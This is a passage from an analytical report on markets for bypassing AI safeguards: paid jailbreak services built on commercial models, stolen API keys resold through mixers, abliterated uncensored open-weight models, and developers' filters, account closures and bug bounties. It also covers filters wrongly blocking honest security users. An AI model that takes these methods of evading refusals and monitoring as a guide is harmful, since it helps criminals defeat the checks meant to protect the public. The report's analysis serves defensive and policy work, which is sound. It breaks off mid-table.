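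In April 2026 Electrek reported that Tesla was detecting these modules remotely and removing FSD from the cars. Owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey said their cars had gone back to basic Autopilot. The cars displayed a message that an unauthorised device had been found and some functions had been disabled for safety. According to Carscoops, South Korea's transport ministry considered the modification illegal, with penalties of up to two years in prison or a fine of about $13,000.

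Tesla also had a commercial reason to act, since it was close to approval for FSD in Europe and a crash in an illegally unlocked car could have delayed it. Approval would remove most of the demand for the modules in any country that granted it, because owners could get the same feature legally.

### Who is harmed and who can repair the control

Drivers who defeat an attention check endanger themselves first, along with their passengers and anyone nearby, and fear of injury may deter some of them from buying a steering-wheel weight. That fear doesn't deter a truck owner from removing emissions controls, since the owner keeps all the savings and shares the pollution with everyone downwind. Someone who pays for an AI jailbreak to defraud strangers also benefits while other people bear the harm.

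The products also differ in how easily others can notice them. A police officer can see a steering wheel weight through the window, but the driver can quickly pull it off. A deleted truck shows no warning light, although an inspector looking underneath can see that the filter and catalyst are gone. An unlock module is out of sight, but it has to send signals over the car's network, where Tesla's software can detect them.

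Tesla could act against the modules because it still controlled the software that ran FSD. A truck manufacturer can't restore a missing filter with an update, and a delete tune has already replaced the software that would detect that the filter is gone. The manufacturer also has little commercial reason to disable a customer's truck. A company that hosts an AI model is in much the same position as Tesla, while the developer of an open-weight model is in the truck manufacturer's position.

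Even where remote repair works, the company can choose to reverse it. In late August 2026, Tesla appeared to be restoring FSD to some owners it had banned, according to Basenor's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026). The evidence is thin, since Basenor sells Tesla accessories and relied on a social media post. If the report is right, some owners lost the feature for only a few months.

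## Paid jailbreak services since 2023

The first ways around AI safeguards were free. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began sharing jailbreak prompts, texts that get a chatbot to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Some people built these prompts into chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, websites where anyone can publish a custom chatbot, so other users didn't have to copy the text. The earliest malicious chatbot that researchers found on FlowGPT dates from February 27, 2023.

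Paid products followed about six weeks later. On April 12, a seller on Hack Forums advertised CodeGPT for ten of the forum's own tokens. The product used jailbreak prompts to produce malicious code. Malwarebytes' *Jailbroken AIs are helping cybercriminals to hone their craft* (2025) describes the same shift, from jailbreaking public chatbots to selling the results on underground forums.

WormGPT and FraudGPT made the market famous in July 2023. WormGPT cost €109 a month and FraudGPT €90. Both sellers promised help with malicious code, scam websites and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. In August 2023, WormGPT's creator announced it was closing, but payments kept arriving until September 12, and a WormGPT sales website was still online in June 2024.

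### The Malla study

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) recorded these early prices in *Malla*, the first systematic study of the market. "Malla" is their name for malicious applications built on language models. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering late November 2022 to October 2023. Filtering with GPT-4 and checking by hand left 25 advertisements for 14 services. The number of advertisements grew from 2 to 12 during July and August 2023, but the market was still tiny, and one seller had posted 11 of the 25.

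The team also found 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, about 14 for every paid service. Those on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots on the same site. Sellers therefore competed with free versions of much the same product.

The paid services cost between $5 and $199, mostly by monthly subscription. Lin and colleagues contrast this with $399 for traditional malware, but that is the price of one program, the Charybdis worm. The worm is also ready to use, while a chatbot subscriber still has to turn the answers into an attack. Two months of BLACKHATGPT, the most expensive service, cost $398, so a customer who subscribed for longer would have paid more than the worm cost.

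To estimate WormGPT's income, the team traced $28,325 in payments to one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address between July 20 and September 12, 2023. The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged about $990 and the 57 Ethereum payments about $27, so the number of payments is a poor guide to the number of subscribers. The total also doesn't show how many customers got what they paid for. The researchers paid on the websites of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access to any of them.

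Researchers obtained nine services, buying seven and getting two as free samples. Most ran on other companies' models. BadGPT and XXXGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models. FreedomGPT appeared to use an uncensored version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Quality varied widely. Some services produced malicious code that compiled, while others were better at writing phishing emails.

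By March 2024 only four of the nine still worked. Two had stopped because their websites had shut down, and three because OpenAI had retired the models they relied on. That routine product decision closed more of these services than any enforcement action in the study. Of the 25 advertisements, 24 were still up, including those for services that no longer existed.

### WormGPT's successors

Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product ended. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* describes two successors that sellers advertised on BreachForums, a cybercrime forum, in October 2024 and February 2025. Customers subscribed and used them through chatbots on the messaging app Telegram. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks tested both and found that one ran on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok.

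According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), modern versions of WormGPT share no code with the original, and the name has become a generic label for unrestricted AI. Because anyone can use the name, buyers can infer little from it about the product. FraudGPT also survives, but as a simple interface to jailbroken commercial models.

The models behind these services have changed much more than the sales pitch. The 2023 services ran on models that could write a passable email or a short program. Newer services can use far more capable models, so the same kind of jailbreak is worth more to a buyer. ReliaQuest, a security company that monitors criminal forums, found that forum users had moved from dedicated criminal models to discounted accounts, uncensored open-weight models and jailbreaks for mainstream models.

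### Reselling a jailbroken commercial model

The cheapest way to start a jailbreak service is to rent access to a commercial model and add a jailbreak. The seller then controls only the website, the payment system and the jailbreak text, and the AI company can cut off access to the model.

Kriminal, a recent example, is advertised as having "no filters, no guardrails" on an open-web site that appears in Google search. Subscriptions run from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the service's suppliers were listed in the site's code. Grok handled the main chat service, while a routing company supplied models from Mistral and Meta. The site also offered Anthropic's Claude for long documents, though the code did not show how the seller obtained it. The seller had denied on a cybercrime network that Kriminal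 was a jailbreak on top of somebody else's model.

SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported these findings on August 19 and described Kriminal as one of the most popular tools of its kind. Kriminal's site claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, about eight messages per user. At the standard price of ten cents each, those messages would have brought in $1,840, which suggests a small business.

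ThreatDown considers Kriminal hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part of the operation. That is true of the hosting and payment companies, but xAI receives the requests. It could stop most of the service by closing one account, at least until the seller opened another or switched models.

Xanthorox was a more expensive service, at $300 a month or $2,500 a year for an advanced package. Its developer said it used custom-built models on private servers. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for the security company Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Xanthorox wrote effective malicious code, but it could not browse the internet and had no information about fairly recent software flaws. It also carried instructions to ignore safeguards, which a model built without safeguards would be unlikely to need. Xanthorox identified its underlying model as Google's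 Gemini Pro, and Google confirmed that the service had been using its models in violation of its rules.

The seller also had a rule that customers who made phishing sites or copied a bank's website would lose their accounts. Sancho and colleagues think he left out internet access for a similar reason, because obviously criminal activity might have led Google to notice the service. If so, Google's monitoring limited what Xanthorox's customers could do even though the seller had got past the model's refusals.

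A seller needs very little money to enter this market. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking seller known as Trim, whom Cato's researchers followed on a criminal forum. On March 31, 2026, Trim posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude. By June 21 he was advertising AI Pentest Checker, which scans websites for security weaknesses using Claude, a Chinese model called GLM-5 and 14 conventional scanning tools. He said he had bought access to Claude from a Telegram reseller for $4. The first 50 testers could use the product free.

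If what Trim says is true, Anthropic could close the account behind his service and he could replace it for another $4. The interruption would be a bigger problem for him, as would finding a new jailbreak if Anthropic had also improved its safeguards. A jailbreak seller may need only a new password to resume business, which is less work than designing a new jammer, as Rocky Mountain Radar had to do after its first legal defeat.

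### Selling stolen access

Trim's $4 purchase was part of a larger trade in access to AI accounts, much of it stolen. Each request a program sends to a commercial model includes an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who steals the key can run the model at the account holder's expense, a crime known as LLMjacking.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that the company's security teams investigated that year. It describes a division of labour, which David (2026) explains in *LLMjacking*. One group of criminals steals access keys for AI models, often from cloud accounts or from code that programmers have carelessly made public. Others run "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys and sell subscribers access to the models. In several cases, the thieves switched on an AI service that the victim had never used.

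A mixer named Jet Night sold supposedly unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month, and Google believes it ran on stolen keys. In one incident, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Google attributed nearly $1 million in charges on one victim's account to Jet Night, as much as about 16,000 monthly subscriptions would bring in. Kriminal's seller has to charge more than he pays for his models, but Jet Night's could charge a tiny fraction of what the models cost because someone else was paying for them.

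Individual victims also get large bills. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who found a $25,000 charge for AI use he had never authorised.

Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes an automated buyer on Exploit, a Russian-language criminal forum, that paid wholesale prices for stolen Claude login sessions. It paid $35 for a session on the most expensive plan if at least half the usage allowance seemed to be left, and $5 if the allowance was almost gone. For sessions on the cheapest paid plan, it paid between $0.50 and $2. SecurityBrief reported Google's finding that average underground prices for stolen AI accounts had more than doubled within the year. The increase could reflect growing demand or a shortage of working accounts.

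Stolen access defeats account checks because requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, but it usually isn't a jailbreak, since the model's trained refusals and filters still apply. Trellix describes a reseller called CheapAI that offered access at 65% below official prices with no extra filters. Trellix treats this as unfiltered access, but the seller promised only not to add to the AI company's own restrictions, so a customer who wanted help with a crime might still need a jailbreak.

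Many customers probably just want a bargain. David saw offers of "unlimited premium AI" on Reddit for about $20 a month. These customers use a mixer as a source of stolen goods, but it is a bypass product for people whom an AI company has banned or does not serve. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found sellers supplying banned users and customers in sanctioned countries. Nobody has published a breakdown of buyers by motive.

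### Underground uncensored models

A seller who runs an uncensored model on his own computers doesn't need an account with an AI company, so none can cut him off. But he has to pay for the computers, and the model is usually weaker than the best commercial ones. Sellers offer such models openly, but some aim theirs at criminals.

APEX AI appeared on the criminal forum DarkForums in the first half of 2026. Its seller said a customer could enter a target's name and receive a complete plan for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The tool was supposed to run on the customer's own equipment, so the seller could not later cut off access and no AI company could inspect the requests. Forum users showed interest within a day, but the security company Trellix could not verify that the tool worked as described.

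A possibly related seller, ApexDev, offered a product with almost the same name on Exploit for $100 a month. Sophos' *AI in the underground* dates the launch to April 12. The unusually modest advertisement described the product as ordinary AI and "a tool, not a wizard", and warned that serious work still required skill. Trellix thinks this web-based product was probably the successor to the self-hosted one. If so, the change gave the seller a monthly income and control over who used the product. Customers became less independent, since they did not get a complete copy of the software that they could pass on or keep using without paying.

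MessiahGPT's seller said he had trained a large model from scratch on criminal manuals and leaked documents, without any safety training. Users got 50 free requests, then paid from $8 a month. Trellix could not confirm any of the technical claims, which are hard to believe at that price because training a competitive model from scratch is extremely expensive, while altering an existing open-weight model is cheap. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* reports on Luciferus, another uncensored service, which its seller advertised underground.

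The table compares the main products, with the latest reported state of each.

| Product | Price | Underlying model | Place of sale | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (original) | €109 a month | Unknown | Hack Forums and its own website | Creator announced closure in August 2023; others reuse the name |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month in 2023 | Jailbroken commercial models, by 2026 | Underground markets and its own website | Still on sale in June 2026 |
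| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Google's Gemini, at least in part | Its own website, Telegram and darknet forums | Still advertising in 2026 |
| Kriminal | $12.99 to $99 a month | Mainly Grok | Open web | Online in August 2026 |
| AI Pentest Checker | Free to the first 50 testers | Claude and GLM-5 | Russian-language forum | In testing in June 2026 |
| Jet Night | About $60 a month | Several leading models, through stolen keys | Subscription to a mixer | Google exposed it in November 2026 |
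| APEX AI (web version) | $100 a month | Unknown | Exploit | On sale in 2026 |
| MessiahGPT | From $8 a month | Unknown; the seller claims his own | BreachForums and its own website | Online in 2026 |

These are advertised prices, and a higher price doesn't reliably indicate better quality. Xanthorox cost more than twenty times as much as Kriminal's cheapest plan, yet both depended on ordinary commercial models.

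### Fraud on buyers

Customers often have no way to check what they are buying. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that experts at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University found sellers charging $60 to $700 for ordinary language models presented as specialised hacking AI. Ordinary subscriptions cost $20 to $50, according to CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026).

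The researchers examined the leaked code of one such service. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. Paying customers got an open-weight Mistral model that answered questions using public articles on cybersecurity. The seller had instructed the model to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. He had falsely advertised that the service could automatically scan a target's network and create viruses that change form to avoid detection.

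Fraud of this kind can drive out sellers whose services work. Suppose a working service is worth $200 a month to a customer who believes that 60% of the services on offer are fake. He should pay no more than 40% of $200, or $80. A seller whose genuine service costs $100 a month to run can't make money at that price, but someone selling a relabelled free model can. As genuine sellers leave, the share of fakes rises and customers should be willing to pay even less.

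Sellers have found partial remedies. Customers can use MessiahGPT's free requests to check whether it refuses, and forums publish reviews and complaints. Some traders on Exploit accept a guarantor, a third party who oversees the deal. These methods work better for an established seller than for a new Telegram bot. A customer who pays in cryptocurrency also has little chance of a refund.

Buyers also can't learn from a free trial whether a service protects their privacy, which may matter more to a criminal than the quality of the answers. Xanthorox's developer promised private servers, but at least some of the requests went to Google. A buyer who believed that promise might have entered details they would not have given to Gemini under their own name.

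Fraud reduces the potential harm per dollar spent, since a customer who receives summaries of public articles gains little. The beginners most likely to be defrauded are also the people a working service would help most. But the market is not harmless, since Xanthorox and some of the 2023 services produced usable malicious code in tests.

### How far to trust the security companies

Most of the evidence on this market since the Malla study comes from companies that sell protection against cybercrime and benefit when customers worry about it. ThreatDown followed its account of Kriminal with an advertisement for a longer report, telling readers they had six months to prepare. Sancho and colleagues recommended Trend Micro's filtering product in the middle of their analysis of Xanthorox.

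The companies also disagree about the state of the market. Rapid7 found it volatile, with many short-lived or deceptive services, while TechRadar's *Weaponized AI could be the biggest security threat facing your business*, an article on research by the security company Group-IB, describes subscription crimeware as a stable and growing business. Rapid7's description fits the record better, since more than half of the services that Lin and colleagues tested disappeared within months, and sellers have kept reusing old brand names for unrelated products.

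A commercial interest doesn't make a finding false, and some of these findings go against that interest. Sancho and colleagues concluded that Xanthorox fell short of its advertising, and Positive Technologies exposed a supposed hacking tool as a fake. Google's confirmation that Xanthorox had used its models is especially credible because it was embarrassing for Google. The weakest evidence is a seller's description of what the product can do. Trellix relied heavily on such descriptions for APEX AI and MessiahGPT, which it acknowledged.

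The companies' warnings also tend to focus on services with sinister names, but the few available figures suggest the trade in stolen access is much larger. In eight hours, the attacker in the Jet Night case made over 27 times as many requests as Kriminal's claimed total. Most of those requests may have been harmless, however, and a single successful request for help with a serious attack could matter more than all the rest.

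## Models sold or given away without safeguards

An AI company can cut off a jailbreak service or a stolen key, but it can't withdraw or repair a copy of its open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Each further copy of such an uncensored model costs almost nothing.

Deleting the original copy of an uncensored model does little once others have repackaged it. Repackagers, who are mostly not the people who altered the models, compress a model so that it runs on an ordinary computer. They don't need the original author's help or permission. One account on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had published 936 repackaged uncensored models. The account and its files disappeared from the site in 2026, but copies survive elsewhere, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of how such models spread.

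### From hobbyists to companies

Hobbyists gave away many of the early uncensored models, but investors soon began funding them too. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* describes how a large venture capital firm gave money to people who made them. The site also asked several models about race and IQ. ChatGPT refused to answer. One uncensored model answered that there was "some evidence" of a link, while another, from the Dolphin family, answered that research did not support one. Removing refusals makes a model answer, but its original training still affects its answers.

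Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, many of them mainstream, later commissioned Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored version of a model from the French company Mistral. 10a Labs found that volunteers then published 73 repackaged copies of it. Venice could not keep the model exclusive, but it could still charge for running it. Its price for one uncensored model was $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, or about 750,000 English words.

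Altering a model used to take some expertise. A free tool released in late 2025 automated the work, and the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The tool produced a little over half of the new models. Other methods produced roughly 150 a month, still more than the earlier total, so the tool can't account for the whole increase.

Demand seems to depend more on convenience than on supply. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, the number of new programs built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. That growth began before the new tool appeared, around the time it became possible to install a model with one command. Hosting companies are even more convenient because their customers install nothing. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers a single connection to several competing hosts of the same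 uncensored models and switches between them automatically, so a customer may not notice if one host closes.

### Counting models and downloads

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords in several languages and reviewed everything 15 prolific producers had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results, classifying 3,471 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as repackaged copies, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown, and the study did not cover other hosting sites or private copies.

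Other counts are similar in size. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, profiled 8,608 uncensored models, which complied with 74% of unsafe requests on average. Many of these models still refuse some of the time, so "uncensored" is partly a sales term. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face was hosting more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated missing safeguards.

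Downloads of uncensored models are harder to estimate. In the post *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, Orr (2026), a co-founder of the AI security company Alice, puts them in the millions. For comparison, *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open models between November 2023 and March 2026. Even 30 million downloads of uncensored models would be only about 1% of that. Neither figure shows how many people use the models, because one person may download many and some people never run the ones they download.

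The programs on GitHub give some idea of what people want. Of the 1,643 that 10a Labs found, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools, and about 6% were for sexual role-play or stories. GPT-5 classed 25% of all the programs as openly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve either honest or harmful purposes. These percentages don't account for how many people use each program, and one popular program may have more users than hundreds of little-used ones.

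### Abliteration

Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, sells online access to uncensored models. It is named after a technique for removing refusals. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that on August 31, 2026, the startup launched a model based on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released that month. On October 23, it launched a cheaper model based on one from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

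Subscriptions started at $20 a month in September (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). The company's product page, *abliterated-model*, listed an earlier model at about $5 per million tokens. At that rate, an exchange of 1,000 tokens costs half a cent, whereas Kriminal, the jailbreak service built mainly on Grok, charged ten cents a message. A company that can advertise openly and needs no stolen or disposable accounts may undercut the underground sellers. The product page also reports that the earlier model refused 3 of 100 harmful test requests.

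On its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the company advertises to security testers, content moderation teams, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors, and promises to spare them "refusal theater". Customers can also buy a control layer that allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request and keeps a log. Because the customer writes the rules, this would help a bank that wants to control its staff but would not restrain a customer who wants to commit fraud.

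Abliteration sets some limits on its models. A spokesperson told Wright that they won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and the August model could not produce images or video. The company evidently thinks some refusals are worth keeping, so it disagrees with larger developers about which requests a model should refuse.

The business appears to be lawful. No federal policy requires American developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the safety checks that the Trump administration proposed in August were voluntary and exempted open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation. A customer who uses the model to break into a computer still commits a crime, but AI law has no equivalent of the Clean Air Act's ban on selling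 parts whose principal effect is to defeat emission controls. Abliteration advertises its product as AI that "doesn't say no", which would be hard to defend under a rule like that.

### The case for models that don't refuse

Security testing is the strongest argument for uncensored models. To learn how well its systems would survive an attack, a company has to attack them, and a model that refuses to write attack code is little help. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) describes the same reasoning for banks testing their own AI agents. Moderation teams have a similar need, because abuse filters have to be trained on examples of abuse that most models won't write.

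Approved access, like Anthropic's for selected cybersecurity defenders, could meet part of this need, but a small testing firm or an independent researcher may not get approval from any company. Many customers had also complained that Fable 5 refused harmless questions about security and biology.

Writers want models that will depict violence, crime or sex. Abliteration's *Unrestricted LLM API Platform* page lists a role-play product alongside services for security and medical research. Others object in principle to a company deciding what they may ask. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free tool for removing refusals, calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it only "turns a model into an answering machine".

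Not all of these arguments require a model with every refusal removed. A novelist doesn't need working malware, and neither does a journalist asking about a politically sensitive subject need help with explosives. In July 2026 the company Multiverse Computing released versions of two Chinese models that, according to its *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026), answer questions on censored topics but still refuse harmful requests. If such versions work as described, they weaken the case for removing every refusal, though they don't meet the needs of security testers.

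### No account to close and no record of use

When somebody runs a model on their own computer, there is no account to close and no log outside the machine. Evidence of misuse is therefore mostly anecdotal. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, and the lack of records also makes it hard to show that misuse is rare.

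Abliteration, a hosted service, could keep records of its customers' requests but chooses not to keep most of them. According to its *Zero Retention* page, it stores the time and size of each request but, by default, neither the question nor the answer. Honest customers with confidential work have good reason to want this. It also means the company would have little chance of noticing a customer's crimes, although it could close the account if it learned of them.

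Hugging Face has more power over supply than any other company, but it uses that power unevenly. Its rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for cyberattacks, but in November Stokel-Walker found several others with similar descriptions still online, some from the same creator. The company did not explain the difference. Because the rule depends on what a model is designed for, a creator can try to get around it by relabelling, as jammer sellers did, deleting the word "offensive" and uploading the same file.

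Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. Deleting copies might still be worthwhile, since three repackagers produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted.

### What the buyer gives up

Someone who chooses an uncensored model usually gives up some ability. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, a figure that Michigan Public also cited in May 2026. In cybersecurity the gap may be smaller. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored highest in Z.ai's own comparison of models on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws. Z.ai had held back the model's weights for safety testing because of its cybersecurity skills.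 Abliteration's version scored 84.5% on the same test, but the company's own results showed closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ahead on some measures, according to Pixel Magazine.

Removing the refusals costs little by comparison. Anthropic altered a copy of GLM-5.3 and ran it through three standard tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Wright (2026) reported in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that the original scored about 90% on all three, while the altered copy scored 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of ability. Anthropic sells closed models and gains when open ones look dangerous, but the tests are public and others can repeat them.

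The buyer's hardware makes a larger difference. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they fill about 377 gigabytes, far more than a laptop can hold in memory. At the same compression, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes, and 41% of the uncensored models in the 10a Labs data have between 3 and 8 billion. So a person who wants complete privacy on a cheap computer has to use a much weaker model than the best open one. Running the best one generally requires renting computers or paying a host, so the user again depends on a company that could refuse them.

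Without an uncensored model, a buyer with a harmful purpose would have to jailbreak a closed one, whose developer may be watching. Many would accept a model that is several months behind to avoid that. If open models match today's closed ones within a year, closed developers' safeguards keep a given ability away from determined misusers for only about that long, unless open developers withhold the weights.

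### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the domestic use of Chinese open models set off a public argument. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, organised an open letter defending open weights on the grounds that they spread the benefits of AI, let customers control their own data and help them avoid being locked in to one supplier. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed it, and OpenAI and Google joined a few days later, as Masnick (2026) recounted in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

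Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign, but said it also opposed a ban. It expressed its concern about misuse most clearly in its September report on GLM-5.3, where it concluded that the model's "lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". It had also accused the Chinese company Alibaba of training models on Claude's answers.

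Masnick, who runs the technology policy site Techdirt, replied that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. He argued that American limits would lead the rest of the world to build on non-American models, and that learning from another model's answers is no more theft than learning from a book. Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial stake in the dispute. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models and has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, while Anthropic competes with models that people can download for free.

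Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also argued that open models are easier to make safe because more people can inspect them for flaws. That holds for ordinary software, whose users want the repaired version, but not for refusals, because a person who wants an uncensored model will not install a safer one. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, who built a tool for testing how well open models resist tampering, concluded that current defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe. One of them, Rambhatla, nevertheless called open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the university's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

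The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are weak, but not a ban on Chinese models as the remedy. Of the uncensored models and copies that 10a Labs found, 57% came from Western models. A ban on use would also restrict law-abiding businesses first, while a criminal could keep a file already on their computer.

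## How AI developers raise the cost of bypassing safeguards

A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep changing the safeguards after release. No developer knows how to stop every jailbreak, so the practical aim is to make jailbreaks hard to find and to disable them quickly. Anthropic described this strategy in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wanted any jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 to be either narrow or very expensive to produce, and it monitored use to catch the ones that worked.

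Apart from the fees for using the model, a jailbreak seller's main monthly costs are roughly

monthly cost = *J*/*T* + *A*/*L*

A developer can raise a seller's costs by making jailbreaks more expensive to find, making them stop working sooner, raising the price of an account, or closing accounts sooner. Closing accounts sooner may achieve little on its own. Trim, the forum seller who said he had bought access to Claude for $4, would pay about $120 a month for new accounts if Anthropic closed his account every day. Ten customers paying $20 each would more than cover that.

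### Filters and wrongful refusals

Filters raise *J* because the seller has to get past them as well as the model's trained refusals. If a trick gets past the refusals once in five attempts and the filter once in twenty, and the two work independently, it gets past both once in a hundred attempts. In practice they are not fully independent, since the same odd request may get past both, but every failed attempt gives the developer a reason to close the account. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, announced on its blog an automated technique that produces jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Automation saves the attacker time, but the program still has to send its requests to the developer.

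Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the filters reaches only material of little use in an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The filters also block honest users, such as security professionals who do penetration testing and write exploits as part of their normal work. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking such requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. VKTR reported that, at launch, most biology and chemistry requests also went to a weaker model.

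Most of the people the filters stop are probably honest. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the filters flag 4% of all sessions, including the malicious one. Of the 400 flagged sessions, 399 would be harmless. The true proportion of malicious sessions is unknown, but when misuse is rare, even an accurate filter will mostly flag harmless sessions.

When a safeguard flags a harmless request by mistake, sending it to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer. Fable 5 sends flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which can't complete the riskiest ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's own apps do this automatically, but The Decoder reported that programs connecting directly to the model get a refusal unless the programmer has turned on the fallback. A seller who offers Fable 5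 without a working jailbreak is therefore selling an older model's answers on the subjects many criminals care about.

After complaints about Fable 5, Anthropic made its later model, Claude Opus 5, fall back less often. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a first check that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check. Anthropic also left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, which should reduce what a buyer gains from a successful jailbreak.

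The strongest filters cover only part of what jailbreak services sell. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters block phishing that delivers malicious software, but they don't cover scams that involve no hacking. Separate filters cover some of the subjects that the cybersecurity filters don't.

### Closing accounts and checking customers

C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* lists account warnings, account closures and blocks on fraudulent sign-ups among Anthropic's countermeasures. Closures limit how long a seller can use an account, and blocking fraudulent sign-ups makes the account harder to replace. Neither measure does much against stolen accounts.

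Anthropic admits that its policy of keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". Banks and law firms that handle confidential work may prefer a host, such as Abliteration, that keeps less of their data.

Anthropic uses a stricter control, vetted access, for Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use. A seller would have to steal access from an approved organisation or pass as one. This mainly burdens honest users the company hasn't approved, who have to use Fable 5 with its filters.

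### Paying for jailbreaks before criminals use them

Reward programmes pay outsiders to report jailbreaks so that the developer can fix them. In February 2025 Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to four people who had beaten every level of a public test of its new filters. That May it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. In its report on the safeguards it introduced that month, Anthropic said its reward programme and other testing had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and it had fixes for all of them.

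A $25,000 reward is large compared with what most sellers could expect to earn. At Xanthorox's price of $300 a month, a seller would need about seven customers for a full year to bring in that much, before paying for the model. Rewards are less effective with people who enjoy publishing jailbreaks or would rather not deal with the company. They barely affect honest users unless fixing the reported flaw makes the filters stricter.

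Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a reward programme in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. This is encouraging, but 1,000 hours from many people of differing skill is weaker evidence than 1,000 hours from the best attackers.

### How long a jailbreak takes to find

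AISI measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The table includes some of its results and two from other testers.

| Period | System | Type of misuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | A leading system | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Six months later | Another leading system | Biological | Over 7 hours |
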